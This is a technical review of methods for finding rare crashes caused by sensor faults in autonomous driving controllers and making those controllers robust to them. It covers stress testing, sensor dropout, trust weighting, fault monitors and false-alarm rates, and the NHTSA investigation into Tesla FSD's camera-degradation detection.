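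In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the program controlled both a pedestrian's movements at a crossing and the noise in the car's sensors. The most likely crashes used hardly any sensor noise, because a change in the pedestrian's path was a more probable cause. The pedestrian was to blame in two of the three scenarios, so those crashes didn't show the designer how to improve the car. Someone testing sensors should therefore fix the movements of other road users and let the program control only the fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method also tends to find unavoidable crashes and to repeat the same type. Adding driving knowledge to the reward reduced both problems.

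*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to lidar. In one recorded scene, the program removed 15 lidar points from a turning car at a single moment, and the detector's estimate of the car's heading flipped by almost 180 degrees. An attack that removed points at every moment, regardless of how likely that was, removed 112. Over 123 recorded scenes with simulated rain of 20 to 40 mm an hour, the program made the system lose or misplace a vehicle in 51% of scenes, compared with 25% for random search. In another scene, the rain made a car in the next lane appear to be turning into the vehicle's path, which could cause needless hard braking. These tests were open-loop, so they show perception errors and not crashes.

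**Diffusion-based sampling.** A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, can learn to generate whole sequences of sensor errors. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced the method, which repeatedly retrains the model on the sequences that came closest to a crash. The junction study by Wang and colleagues extended it to any starting position of the two cars. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics card for the direction that had needed 707 million random runs.

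*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck's planning software. In the tests, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the search added noise to that vehicle's perceived position.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a crash | Computing cost per crash |
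|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | None | |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

(The last two rows come after 1,000 training runs each.)

By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 random runs only show that the crash rate in this scenario is below 0.15%. The 94.6% isn't the truck's crash rate either. Stress testing used noise that was far less likely under the assumed model than the diffusion model's noise, and most of its crashes followed a few similar patterns. The diffusion model found only nine crashes, but they were more varied and more plausible. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The other five point to flaws in the planner.

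Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's real sensor noise, but treat their noise model as the upper limit for an acceptable sensor. They argue that a real sensor within this limit should be at least as safe. This doesn't hold for persistent errors, because the model draws new noise at every step. With independent noise, a vehicle would appear at least two standard deviations too far away for 50 steps in a row about once in 10^82 sequences. With one fixed bias per drive, drawn from the same distribution, this would happen once in 44 drives. A search for the "most likely" crash under independent noise will therefore tend to miss crashes caused by biases and freezes.

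**Bayesian fault injection.** *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, a tool that predicts which faults are worth simulating. DriveFI records a fault-free drive and calculates the safety margin at every moment by subtracting the distance the car needs to stop from the free distance ahead. It then uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving software affects the next, to predict the margin after each possible fault. It simulates only the faults predicted to turn a positive margin negative.

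Testing 41 fault types at each of 2,400 moments in a drive would have meant 98,400 tests and taken 615 days. Over three such drives with the Apollo software, DriveFI took under 4 hours to pick out 561 faults, each lasting one frame, and 460 of them proved hazardous when simulated. All 460 fell in 68 of the 7,200 moments, typically when the car first registered a pedestrian, when it began to brake, or when it was in a bend with no vehicle to follow.

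By comparison, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards, but this overstates the advantage of selecting faults. If the random injections had come from the same list as the selected faults, about eight would be expected to cause hazards. Nearly half of them instead flipped bits in the graphics processor, and these errors rarely reached the controls. The paper's 3,690-fold speed-up also leaves out the 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults. Including those hours reduces the speed-up to a few hundred times.

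DriveFI corrupts values inside the software, such as an object's distance or the throttle command. Some of these changes, like removing a pedestrian from the list of objects, closely imitate a sensor fault. An end-to-end network has no such list, so a tester would have to build the statistical model from its inputs and outputs alone.

**Genetic search.** *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents the method that deals most directly with damaged sensors. The program varies the settings of camera and lidar faults, keeps the most dangerous ones, and combines and alters them to create the next batch. It also runs each test without the fault to exclude crashes that would have happened anyway. More than 60% of the violations it found in simulation also occurred on a real vehicle. The search doesn't account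 for how common each setting is, so its results can't be turned into a crash rate.

Language models can now help write such tests. *FaultGene* (2026) uses one to turn descriptions of sensor faults into CARLA scenarios. For a PilotNet lane-keeping network, 90% of the scenarios from a specially trained model ran successfully, compared with 74% of those from a single request to a language model. This saves testers time but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often a rare crash happens.

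### What the estimate depends on

Importance sampling can't correct a wrong p(x). If the tester assumes that one fault in 100 is a frozen lidar and the true share is one in ten, the contribution of frozen lidars to the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, however many runs the tester adds. Public data on fault frequency is scarce, so this is probably the largest error in most estimates. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their crash probability means little without a realistic model of traffic, but point out that the search still finds dangerous situations when the model is inaccurate.

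When better data on fault frequencies becomes available, the tester can recalculate the weights instead of running new simulations if the log contains the fault settings for each run. This works only for faults that the original runs covered reasonably well.

The predictor may miss failures that appear only in the finished controller. An early version might steer mainly by the track edges and ignore its speed reading. If a later version learns to use that reading for braking, a frozen speed sensor becomes dangerous, even though all the earlier data suggest it is harmless. The tester's main chance of noticing the danger is in the tenth of the runs that are drawn at random.

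Further training does not always make a controller safer, either. In a second experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a controller that kept a simulated human figure standing. The last version was not the most reliable, and random testing could not rank 36 of the 50 because the figure never fell during their tests. A tester should therefore repeat the search after each round of training.

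### Adding up the risk

The chance of a crash given a fault is one of three numbers that determine how much the fault adds to the danger of driving:

- crashes per hour = sum over all faults of (fault rate per hour × chance that the fault goes undetected × chance of a crash given the undetected fault)

The figures in this example are invented:

| Fault | Faults per million hours | Undetected | Crash if undetected | Crashes per million hours |
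|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-sun glare | 20,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| Frozen lidar | 100 | 20% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Slipped camera mount | 10 | 90% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Total | | | | 0.85 |

The slipped mount is the rarest fault but causes more than half of the crashes, because the car seldom detects it. Glare is 2,000 times as common but causes less than half as many crashes.

Common faults need the most precise crash probabilities. If the tester had done only 3,000 glare runs, none of which crashed, the 95% upper bound on the crash probability would be 0.1%. Glare alone could then cause up to 2 crashes per million hours, more than twice the total in the table. Lowering the bound to the 0.01% in the table would take 30,000 runs without a crash.

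The tester should calculate the crash rate separately for each severity level, because severe faults are usually both more dangerous and easier to detect. Suppose half of all faults are mild, with a 50% chance of going undetected and a 0.01% chance of then causing a crash. The other half are severe, with a 1% chance of going undetected and a 10% chance of then causing a crash. Calculating each level separately and adding the results gives about 0.05 crashes per 100 faults. Multiplying the average chance of going undetected by the average chance of a crash gives about 1.3 crashes per 100 faults, which is about 24 times too high.

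The sum also leaves out crashes that happen after the car has detected a fault, for example when it stops in a live lane. These need a separate term, which is the fault rate multiplied by the chance of detection and the chance of a crash during the fallback.

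## Training a controller to tolerate bad sensor input

Once a search has shown which faults cause crashes, the tester can train the controller to cope with them. The retrained controller may drive slightly worse when its sensors work, which is nearly all the time, so its score with clean sensors matters as much as its score with bad ones. Suppose a fault is present for 1% of driving hours, and the car crashes 10 times per million hours with a fault and once per million hours without. If retraining halves the crash rate with a fault but raises the rate without one by 10%, the overall rate rises from 1.09 to 1.14 crashes per million hours.

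Driving controllers are not yet routinely trained to tolerate bad sensor input. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that most controllers trained by reinforcement learning still combine data from few sensors, and that perception designed for noisy input is not standard.

The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the fault:

| Method | Assumption |
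|---|---|
| Training with the fault itself | The real fault resembles the simulated one |
| Switching off whole sensors | A sensor is missing, and the car knows which one |
| Weighting sensors by estimated trust | The damage is visible in the data |
| Adding stored street images | The car still knows where it is |
| Training against worst-case errors | No input is wrong by more than a set amount |
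| Memory and filtering | The fault is brief |

The simplest method is to train the controller with the fault itself. In the TORCS test by Chhor and colleagues, this raised the controller's score under noise but lowered its score with clean input. It doesn't always work. The CARLA driver that Ceccarelli and Secci tested had trained with blurred and noisy images, but blur and noise were still among the faults it handled worst.

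### Switching off whole sensors

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) introduced Sensor Dropout in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* and tested it in TORCS without other cars. Their network received ten numbers describing the car's motion and position, 19 range finder distances and a small colour image. During training, the method randomly removed whole sensors but never all three at once. At the start of training, the seven possible combinations were equally likely, so each sensor was present 57% of the time.

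The network first converts each sensor's data into a list of numbers called features, then adds these up with different weights. If most of the features disappear, the sums shrink and the later layers receive unfamiliar values. Sensor Dropout corrects for this by multiplying the remaining features:

- scaling factor = total number of features / number of features still present

Images supplied 87.9% of the features, so losing them leaves 12.1% and makes the scaling factor 1/0.121, or about 8.3. Losing the other two sensors instead gives a factor of only 1.14. The scaling also multiplies errors, so a range finder error is about eight times as large at this point in the network when the camera is off.

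When Liu and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the sensors, the Sensor Dropout network's score fell by 9.8% and the comparison system's fell by 51.7%. The comparison system consisted of three controllers with one sensor each and a selector, trained only with perfect sensors, that chose between them. The noisy scores and these percentages imply that the Sensor Dropout network already scored about 68% higher with clean sensors. Because the systems differed in more than Sensor Dropout, the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from it and how much from using all the sensors together. If the Sensor Dropout network also trained without noise, as the paper's description suggests, its small drop is mild evidence that training with missing sensors helps a controller handle a fault it hasn't trained on.

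A second test blocked some of the sensors completely. A network trained without any dropout drove badly once it lost the image, but the Sensor Dropout network could drive even without the image and range finders. It still had enough information to steer, because the ten remaining numbers included the car's exact position and angle on the track, which are all that the steering rule in the worked example needs.

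The blocked-sensor test also assumed that the system had already detected the failure, so the software could remove the right features and apply the right scaling. If a camera sends a black or frozen picture and no monitor detects the fault, the software does neither. *RAPID* (2026) points out that research on this kind of training typically assumes the failure has already been detected.

Liu and colleagues report a slightly lower final training score with Sensor Dropout than without it, but no apparent loss of performance in a later test with all sensors working.

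### Keeping the commands consistent

A network trained this way acts like seven controllers in one, and the car switches between them when a sensor cuts out. If their commands differ, the steering jerks. Liu and colleagues added a penalty for disagreement:

- extra loss = λ × sum over training samples of (command − command from the best combination)²

The "best combination" is the set of sensors for which the network currently predicts the highest reward, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The next table shows how much the steering command varied between sensor combinations for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, NAF and DDPG.

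| Algorithm | No Sensor Dropout | Sensor Dropout | Sensor Dropout and extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAF | 0.1177 | 0.0819 | 0.0135 |
| DDPG | 0.3329 | 0.0302 | 0.0290 |

The extra loss accounted for most of the improvement with NAF but added little with DDPG, where Sensor Dropout alone had already removed 91% of the variation. Producing similar commands from different sensor combinations makes switching between them smoother, but all seven combinations can still lead to the same wrong command.

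### Sensor dropout on real robots

Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026), in *MAMMOTH*, applied the idea to an off-road robot with a colour camera, a thermal camera, a lidar and a speed reading. Training removed each input except the thermal camera about half the time. They then switched off one sensor at a time and counted collisions per minute:

| Sensor switched off | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
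| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Colour camera | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Thermal camera | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lidar | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Speed | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The robot kept working without any one of its sensors, but each test lasted only 12 minutes. Rates of 0.7 and 1.2 collisions per minute therefore mean about 8 and 14 collisions, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is also the most likely reason the robot did better at night without its thermal camera. Kotian and colleagues compared several network designs but not the same network trained without dropout, so the results don't show how much dropout helped. The robot also averaged only 0.8 m/s, which gave it far more time to react than a car has.

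Training with random dropout can make a controller perform worse. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel. With all its sensors working, the robot completed 14 of 30 trials after normal training but only 4 of 30 after training with random dropout.

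An alternative to random dropout removes whichever input the network currently relies on most. Training starts without dropout, raises it to 60% of samples and ends without it. The resulting robot completed 15 of 30 trials, both with normal camera input and when the software blanked all the cameras for a random tenth of its planning steps. The normally trained robot fell to 2 of 30 with the same blanking. These figures are rough because each task had only five trials. The robot trained with targeted dropout also did worse on one task, failing all five attempts to close a zip, while the normally trained robot succeeded three times. The targeted version also had an extra term that balanced the network's reliance on its inputs, so the choice of which input to remove may not fully explain the difference from random dropout.

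Some sensors are too important to do without. If the racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) loses its inertial sensor, its wheel speeds or both of its position sources, a fixed rule triggers an emergency stop.

### Weighting sensors by estimated trust

Sensor Dropout treats a sensor as either working or missing, but a splash of mud on a camera lens leaves most of its image usable. The CARLA system by Tao and colleagues estimates the damage in each region of the camera image and lidar scan, and gives damaged regions less weight.

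It learns this from the simulated faults described earlier and their damage maps, which rate each pixel from 0 to 1. For each region, the network predicts its own uncertainty, and training pushes that prediction towards a target:

- log(uncertainty with the fault) = log(uncertainty without it) + α × damage

For the camera, α is 3, so a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times (e³) its normal uncertainty, and a half-damaged one about 4.5 times. The system then multiplies each region's features by a weight that shrinks as uncertainty grows. A second weight sets how much the camera and the lidar each contribute, with a minimum of 15% for either. The damage map is available only in training. While driving, the system estimates the damage from the sensor data, so it doesn't need a separate fault signal.

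Tao and colleagues tested the system on 36 CARLA routes with a fault present throughout. They compared it with TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar features without estimating damage, and with a network that gives both sensors equal weight. These are the driving scores:

| Corrupted sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | Weighting by trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
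| Lidar | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, so no single row is conclusive, although the difference is in the same direction in all three. If TransFuser was trained only on clean data, part of the gap comes from training on these faults and not from the weighting. The main comparison has no row for clean sensors, so it doesn't show how much the method lowers the score when the sensors work properly.

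The driving test drew its faults from the same 13 types used in training, with new random patterns and some higher severities. A separate test used random and elliptical patches that did not copy any training fault. With about half of each sensor covered, the median error of the planned path was about 0.3 m with the weighting and 1.3 m without it. The result is encouraging for unfamiliar patterns of missing data, but removing the weighting was itself a handicap for a network trained with it.

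The system depends on an accurate damage map. Tao and colleagues rate colour shift as mild, assigning it at most 7% damage in training, so the target uncertainty is at most 1.2 times normal. In the test, uncertainty rose by only about 10%. Yet a failed colour filter ruined the performance of the car detectors that Ceccarelli and Secci tested. If a designer underestimates a fault, the network will learn to rely on the damaged image.

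The weighting also cannot help when a sensor's signal is completely lost. The estimated uncertainty rises sharply, but no region is left to rely on. For this case, Tao and colleagues suggest a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback.

### Adding stored street images

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave driving networks stored Google Street View images as an additional input. The system uses the car's position and intended route to retrieve 20 images at 5-metre intervals, covering about the next 100 m. Because these images were taken earlier, a dirty lens on the car does not affect them, and they may show a stop sign or crossing that snow on the lens is hiding.

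The researchers added dirt to the camera images of one planner and scored it with and without the stored images:

| Camera | Without stored images | With stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Training followed the planner's usual procedure, and the dirt appeared only in the test, so the result is unusually direct evidence that the stored images help with faults absent from training. They added 11.8 points under heavy mud but only 3.5 under frost, slightly less than with a clean camera.

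Wrong stored images did surprisingly little harm. With a clean camera and stored images from 500 m away, the score was 45.3, still just above that of the planner without stored images. The network has learned default inputs it can use when the stored images don't match the scene. Without these defaults, the score fell to 38.5. Combining a muddy camera with a wrong satellite position would be a harder test, since the network would have neither a good view nor the right images.

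Stored images can't show a pedestrian or the current colour of a traffic light, so they help with the road more than with traffic. The scores also come from NAVSIM, not a full closed-loop drive. With clean sensors, the method doesn't lower the score. It adds about 9 milliseconds to each plan and needs 939 MB of storage for 6.5 km² of city.

### Training against worst-case errors

Another approach is to assume a limit on the size of the error without specifying its cause. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) imagine an opponent that changes the controller's readings at every step, replacing the true state s with any state in an allowed set B(s), for example those in which no reading is off by more than ε. The controller acts on the false state, but the car continues from the true one.

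They prove a limit on the damage:

- largest loss of total reward ≤ α × D
- α = 2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × largest reward in one step

D is the largest change that an allowed error can make to the controller's choice of action, from 0 (the same choice) to 1 (a completely different one). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800 and the total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. The bound is more useful as a reason for the training method, which penalises the controller for the largest change in its command that an allowed error can cause.

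Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, not cars. For a walking human figure, it raised the score under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074 and the score without an attack from 5,271 to 6,624. A controller trained without the penalty, but with its readings attacked during half of the training steps, scored only 234 without an attack.

The results also show that random noise is a weak test of how well a controller tolerates sensor errors. A simulated one-legged robot with normal training scored 3,168 with clean readings, 2,915 with random errors and 734 with the worst errors of the same size.

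*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the formulation also covers natural sensor noise. However, the proof requires each error to depend only on the current state, under a rule that doesn't change over time. It therefore covers a constant bias below the limit, but not a frozen or late reading, which depends on an earlier state. Mud on a lens changes pixels by more than any small limit allows. In the video game tests, for example, each pixel could change by only 1/255 of the brightness range.

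A small change in the command doesn't guarantee a small change in the car's position, either. In the worked steering example, a 0.5 m bias moves the car by 0.5 m whatever the gains are, so a less sensitive controller would only reach that offset more slowly. The bound compares the controller's commands with those it would give on clean readings, so a controller that ignored its sensors would satisfy the bound and still drive badly.

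Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried worst-case training on a left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. The controller set only the car's acceleration, from its own speed and heading and the relative position and speed of six nearby vehicles. A second network learned to plan a series of input errors that would cause a collision, and the controller trained against it. These are the success rates:

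| Largest error in any input | Standard training (PPO) | Earlier robust method (DARRL) | New method (IGCARL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 41.3% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 3.5% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

At the largest error, the new method outperformed the earlier one by 19 percentage points, which the paper gives as a relative improvement of 27.9%. With clean inputs, the car drove about 4% more slowly than with standard training.

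Both robust methods did better with errors of up to 0.05 than with errors of up to 0.03. An attacker with the larger limit can also choose the smaller errors, so if the same controllers faced both limits, the attacker missed the worst errors at 0.05, and the true worst-case success rate at that limit is no higher than 74.5%. Fan and colleagues also tried random errors, which changed the new controller's commands only slightly, but they did not measure crashes in that test.

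### Proving that a controller is safe

A formal verification program checks every sensor error in a given range, including the worst one, which an attacker can miss. Given a set of possible inputs and a dangerous command, it either proves mathematically that no input in the set produces the command or finds one that does.

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied a verifier called Marabou to a parking controller with 61 lidar beams. They defined six dangerous commands in three tight situations, such as full throttle with a sharp left turn between two parked cars. The controller gave none of these commands when its readings were clean, but it sometimes did when noise was added, in one case for 11% of the noisy inputs.

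Although the car had not trained with noise, it often stayed still at high noise levels. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that it had learned from heavy collision penalties to move only when the way was clear. Stopping is a good response to an unfamiliar fault in a car park, but it could cause a crash on a motorway.

These checks used individual sets of readings, with 1,000 noisy versions of each situation. Bellotti and colleagues leave ranges of inputs to future work. For one exact set of readings, running the network gives the same answer as a proof. Verification would be more useful over a range, where it could prove, for example, that the car never accelerates towards the wall when each distance is wrong by up to 10 cm.

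Such proofs become much harder for larger networks. In a common type of network, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. A verifier can rule out many of them at once, but the work still grows quickly. The parking controller receives 305 lidar values (five scans of 61 beams), while the camera image in the system by Tao and colleagues has 337,920 values. A verifier can check small brightness changes in every pixel, but a driver would worry more about faults such as mud on the lens, and there is no simple formula that covers every muddy image.

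### Memory and filtering

The simplest filter averages recent readings. Averaging 11 readings taken 20 milliseconds apart reduces independent noise by a factor of 3.3, but it adds a delay of 100 milliseconds. That is nearly half the delay at which the car in the worked steering example starts to weave at 40 m/s. The car's inertia already averages out most independent noise, so the added delay usually does more harm than the filter does good. A median of the last five readings works better against isolated errors, since it excludes up to two wild values and adds only about 40 milliseconds of delay.

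A Kalman filter avoids much of the delay by predicting the next reading from the car's motion and then correcting the prediction:

- estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)
- K = P/(P + R)

P and R are the variances of the errors in the prediction and the reading. If the standard deviations are 0.1 m and 0.5 m, K is 0.01/0.26, or 0.038. A single reading that is wrong by 5 m moves the estimate by only 19 cm. A lasting error still shifts the estimate, however. If K stays the same, a new 0.5 m bias moves it by 0.43 m after one second of readings.

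A network with memory can learn its own version of this prediction. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tested one on a task that required several simulated agents to work together. When one agent's audio was replaced with zeros at random in half of all steps, the success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. According to the paper, a network without memory could not recover from the same fault. The zeros were introduced only after training, so this is some evidence that memory helps with an unfamiliar fault. But the average gap in this test lasts only two steps. A driving controller can use memory to estimate roughly where a hidden car is for a moment, but not to detect that the car has since braked.

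### Leaving a fault out of training

A tester can measure whether training on some sensor faults helps a controller handle faults it hasn't seen. With four fault types (bias, freeze, delay and dropout), the tester trains four controllers, each on a different three, and tests each on the remaining type. The tester then compares them with a controller trained on clean data for the same number of steps, since extra training alone can improve driving.

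A controller trained with sensor faults may end up worse than one trained without them. For example, a controller that has practised without its lidar may rely more on its wheel-speed sensor, which makes a bias in that sensor more dangerous. Liu and colleagues measured a shift of this kind when Sensor Dropout made their networks about equally sensitive to the image and to the other inputs. The new controller therefore needs its own search for rare crashes, because its most dangerous faults may differ from the old one's.

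## Detecting degraded sensors while driving and falling back safely

Training can't prepare a controller for every fault. A controller that tolerates mild glare may still fail when the sun hides most of the road. For such cases, the car needs a monitor that detects sensor degradation and a fallback that can bring the car to a safe state in the time available.

### Five kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it checks | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss |
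|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware self-test | Voltage, temperature, age and number of messages | A loose connector | Mud on the lens |
| Image-quality or blockage detector | Sharpness, overexposed pixels, patches that never change | Glare, mud | A camera that has slipped on its mount |
| Cross-check | Agreement between sensors | A slipped mount, a frozen lidar | Fog that degrades both sensors |
| Unfamiliarity measure | Difference from the training data | Snow, if training had none | A frozen image of an ordinary road |
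| Prediction error | Difference from what earlier readings and commands imply | A sudden jump in position | A slow drift |

A camera covered in mud still delivers images on time and at the right voltage, so it passes a hardware self-test. A blockage detector can find the mud because the scene moves across the image as the car drives, while the dirty patch stays on the same pixels.

Cross-checks detect lasting biases well. Suppose a camera and a lidar each measure the car's distance from the lane centre ten times a second, with independent errors of 0.1 m. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 m. An alarm threshold of five standard deviations is therefore 0.71 m, and a single check will usually miss a 0.5 m bias. Averaging four checks halves the threshold to 0.35 m, and the monitor then catches the bias within 0.4 seconds about 98% of the time.

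When two sensors disagree, software can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. Engineers often add more sensors that measure the same quantity, so that software can find the one that disagrees with the rest and switch it off. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) argue that duplicate sensors would suffer from the same noise. For example, two identical cameras facing a low sun may both miss the car ahead, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the failure.

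### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If it is trained only on images of normal driving, it should rebuild normal images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, therefore measures how unfamiliar an image is. Several monitors, including *DeepGuard* (2021), use this method, which takes little computation.

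An earlier one is SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* by Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019). They recorded the errors on normal laps in a simple driving simulator and fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with no negative values. The alarm threshold is the error that normal driving should exceed only 5% or 1% of the time. In their example, the mean error is 0.038 and the 1% threshold is 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over recent frames so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

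Three driving networks then drove 72 simulations at up to 30 mph, nine in normal conditions and 63 in darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination. An alarm counted as a success only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The paper reports that SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of windows in normal conditions.

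The results for DAVE-2, one of the networks, show that a more sensitive threshold causes more false alarms. The last column converts the false-alarm rate into time, at three seconds per window.

| Threshold | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 4.2% | About 1 minute |
| 1% | 55% | 0.3% | About 17 minutes |

Even the overall rate of 1% means a false alarm every five minutes, which few drivers would accept. In the unfamiliar conditions, about two thirds of DAVE-2's alarms were not soon followed by a failure. Some of these alarms may still have been useful, because the view was poor even though the network happened not to fail.

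Stocco and colleagues tested weather and darkness, not broken sensors. They scored the alarms on recorded images, so no alarm slowed or stopped a car. Reconstruction error may also miss some serious faults. For example, an autoencoder may reconstruct a uniformly grey image with little error because the image contains so little detail.

### Prediction error from a world model

A world model is a network that predicts how the car's surroundings will change, given past sensor readings and the car's own commands. Zollicoffer and colleagues use one called DreamerV3 and measure its "surprise" at each new reading:

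- surprise = KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

Here h summarises the past, x is the new reading, and z is the model's compact description of the present. The model makes the estimate p before the reading arrives and the estimate q afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two estimates are identical and grows the more they differ.

When a car has several sensors, the method looks for the combination with the least surprise and ignores the other sensors. Trying every combination of seven inputs would take 127 comparisons, but a shortcut that ranks the inputs by surprise usually did about as well. Training includes missing inputs because switching off a sensor would otherwise raise the surprise.

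With a single camera, the method rejects an image if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average. The car then relies on the model's prediction until an acceptable image arrives, which the model uses to correct its estimate of the car's situation.

In three CARLA tasks (a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road), the method generally earned higher reward than the alternatives as more inputs failed. Late or repeated images still hurt every method. In the single-camera tests, corrupting more images did more harm than corrupting each one more severely, probably because the model's prediction drifts from reality the longer the car relies on it.

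These results are promising for choosing between sensors but provide little evidence about warning a driver. Zollicoffer and colleagues score the car by its reward, which doesn't show how quickly the monitor detected a fault or how often it rejected a good reading. At least one input also stayed intact in every multi-sensor test. The inputs included overhead maps drawn from the simulator's exact data on the road and traffic, and a real car has no backup that reliable.

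How often a threshold of five standard deviations causes false alarms depends on the distribution of the errors. With ten independent checks a second, normally distributed errors would cause a false alarm about once in 97 hours, while the skewed distribution in the SelfOracle example would cause one about every 23 minutes. Setting the threshold from long recordings of normal driving is therefore safer than setting it from a number of standard deviations.

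### Warning time and false alarms

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 120 m if its monitor takes one second to detect a fault and the driver takes another three seconds to respond to the alert. Braking hard to a stop takes another 64 m, for a total of 184 m. If the car slows at 3 m/s² from the moment it detects the fault until the driver brakes hard, the total falls to 138 m. Slowing during the alert therefore saves 46 m, more than the 30 m saved by detecting the fault one second sooner.

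A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the driver gets one about every three hours. In the earlier invented example, low-sun glare occurred once in 50 hours. A monitor that caught 90% of those cases would give about 20 false alarms for every correct one, and a driver might soon learn to ignore them. To give only one false alarm for every correct one, the monitor would need a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 2,000,000 per check.

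The usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If one check in 100 gives a false alarm and the checks are independent, then at ten checks per second, three false alarms in a row will occur only about once in 28 hours. Waiting for the third alarm delays detection by 0.2 seconds. But a shadow that looks like dirt may stay in view for several seconds and trigger an alarm at every check, so the tester has to measure the real rate on normal drives. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below one in 100 hours takes about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm.

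A monitor can also use two thresholds. Crossing the lower one might only slow the car slightly, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while crossing the higher one alerts the driver or stops the car.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only system, which the driver must supervise. The investigation concerns whether FSD detects when its cameras are degraded and responds safely. It covers about 2.4 million vehicles and followed four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

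Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system through a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the crash to the agency. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles. It counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and updated detectors.

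Tesla judged that the update, if installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. This suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents.

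Outsiders can't check Tesla's technical case because much of it is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publication would help competitors and asked NHTSA to withhold the marked material permanently. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version.

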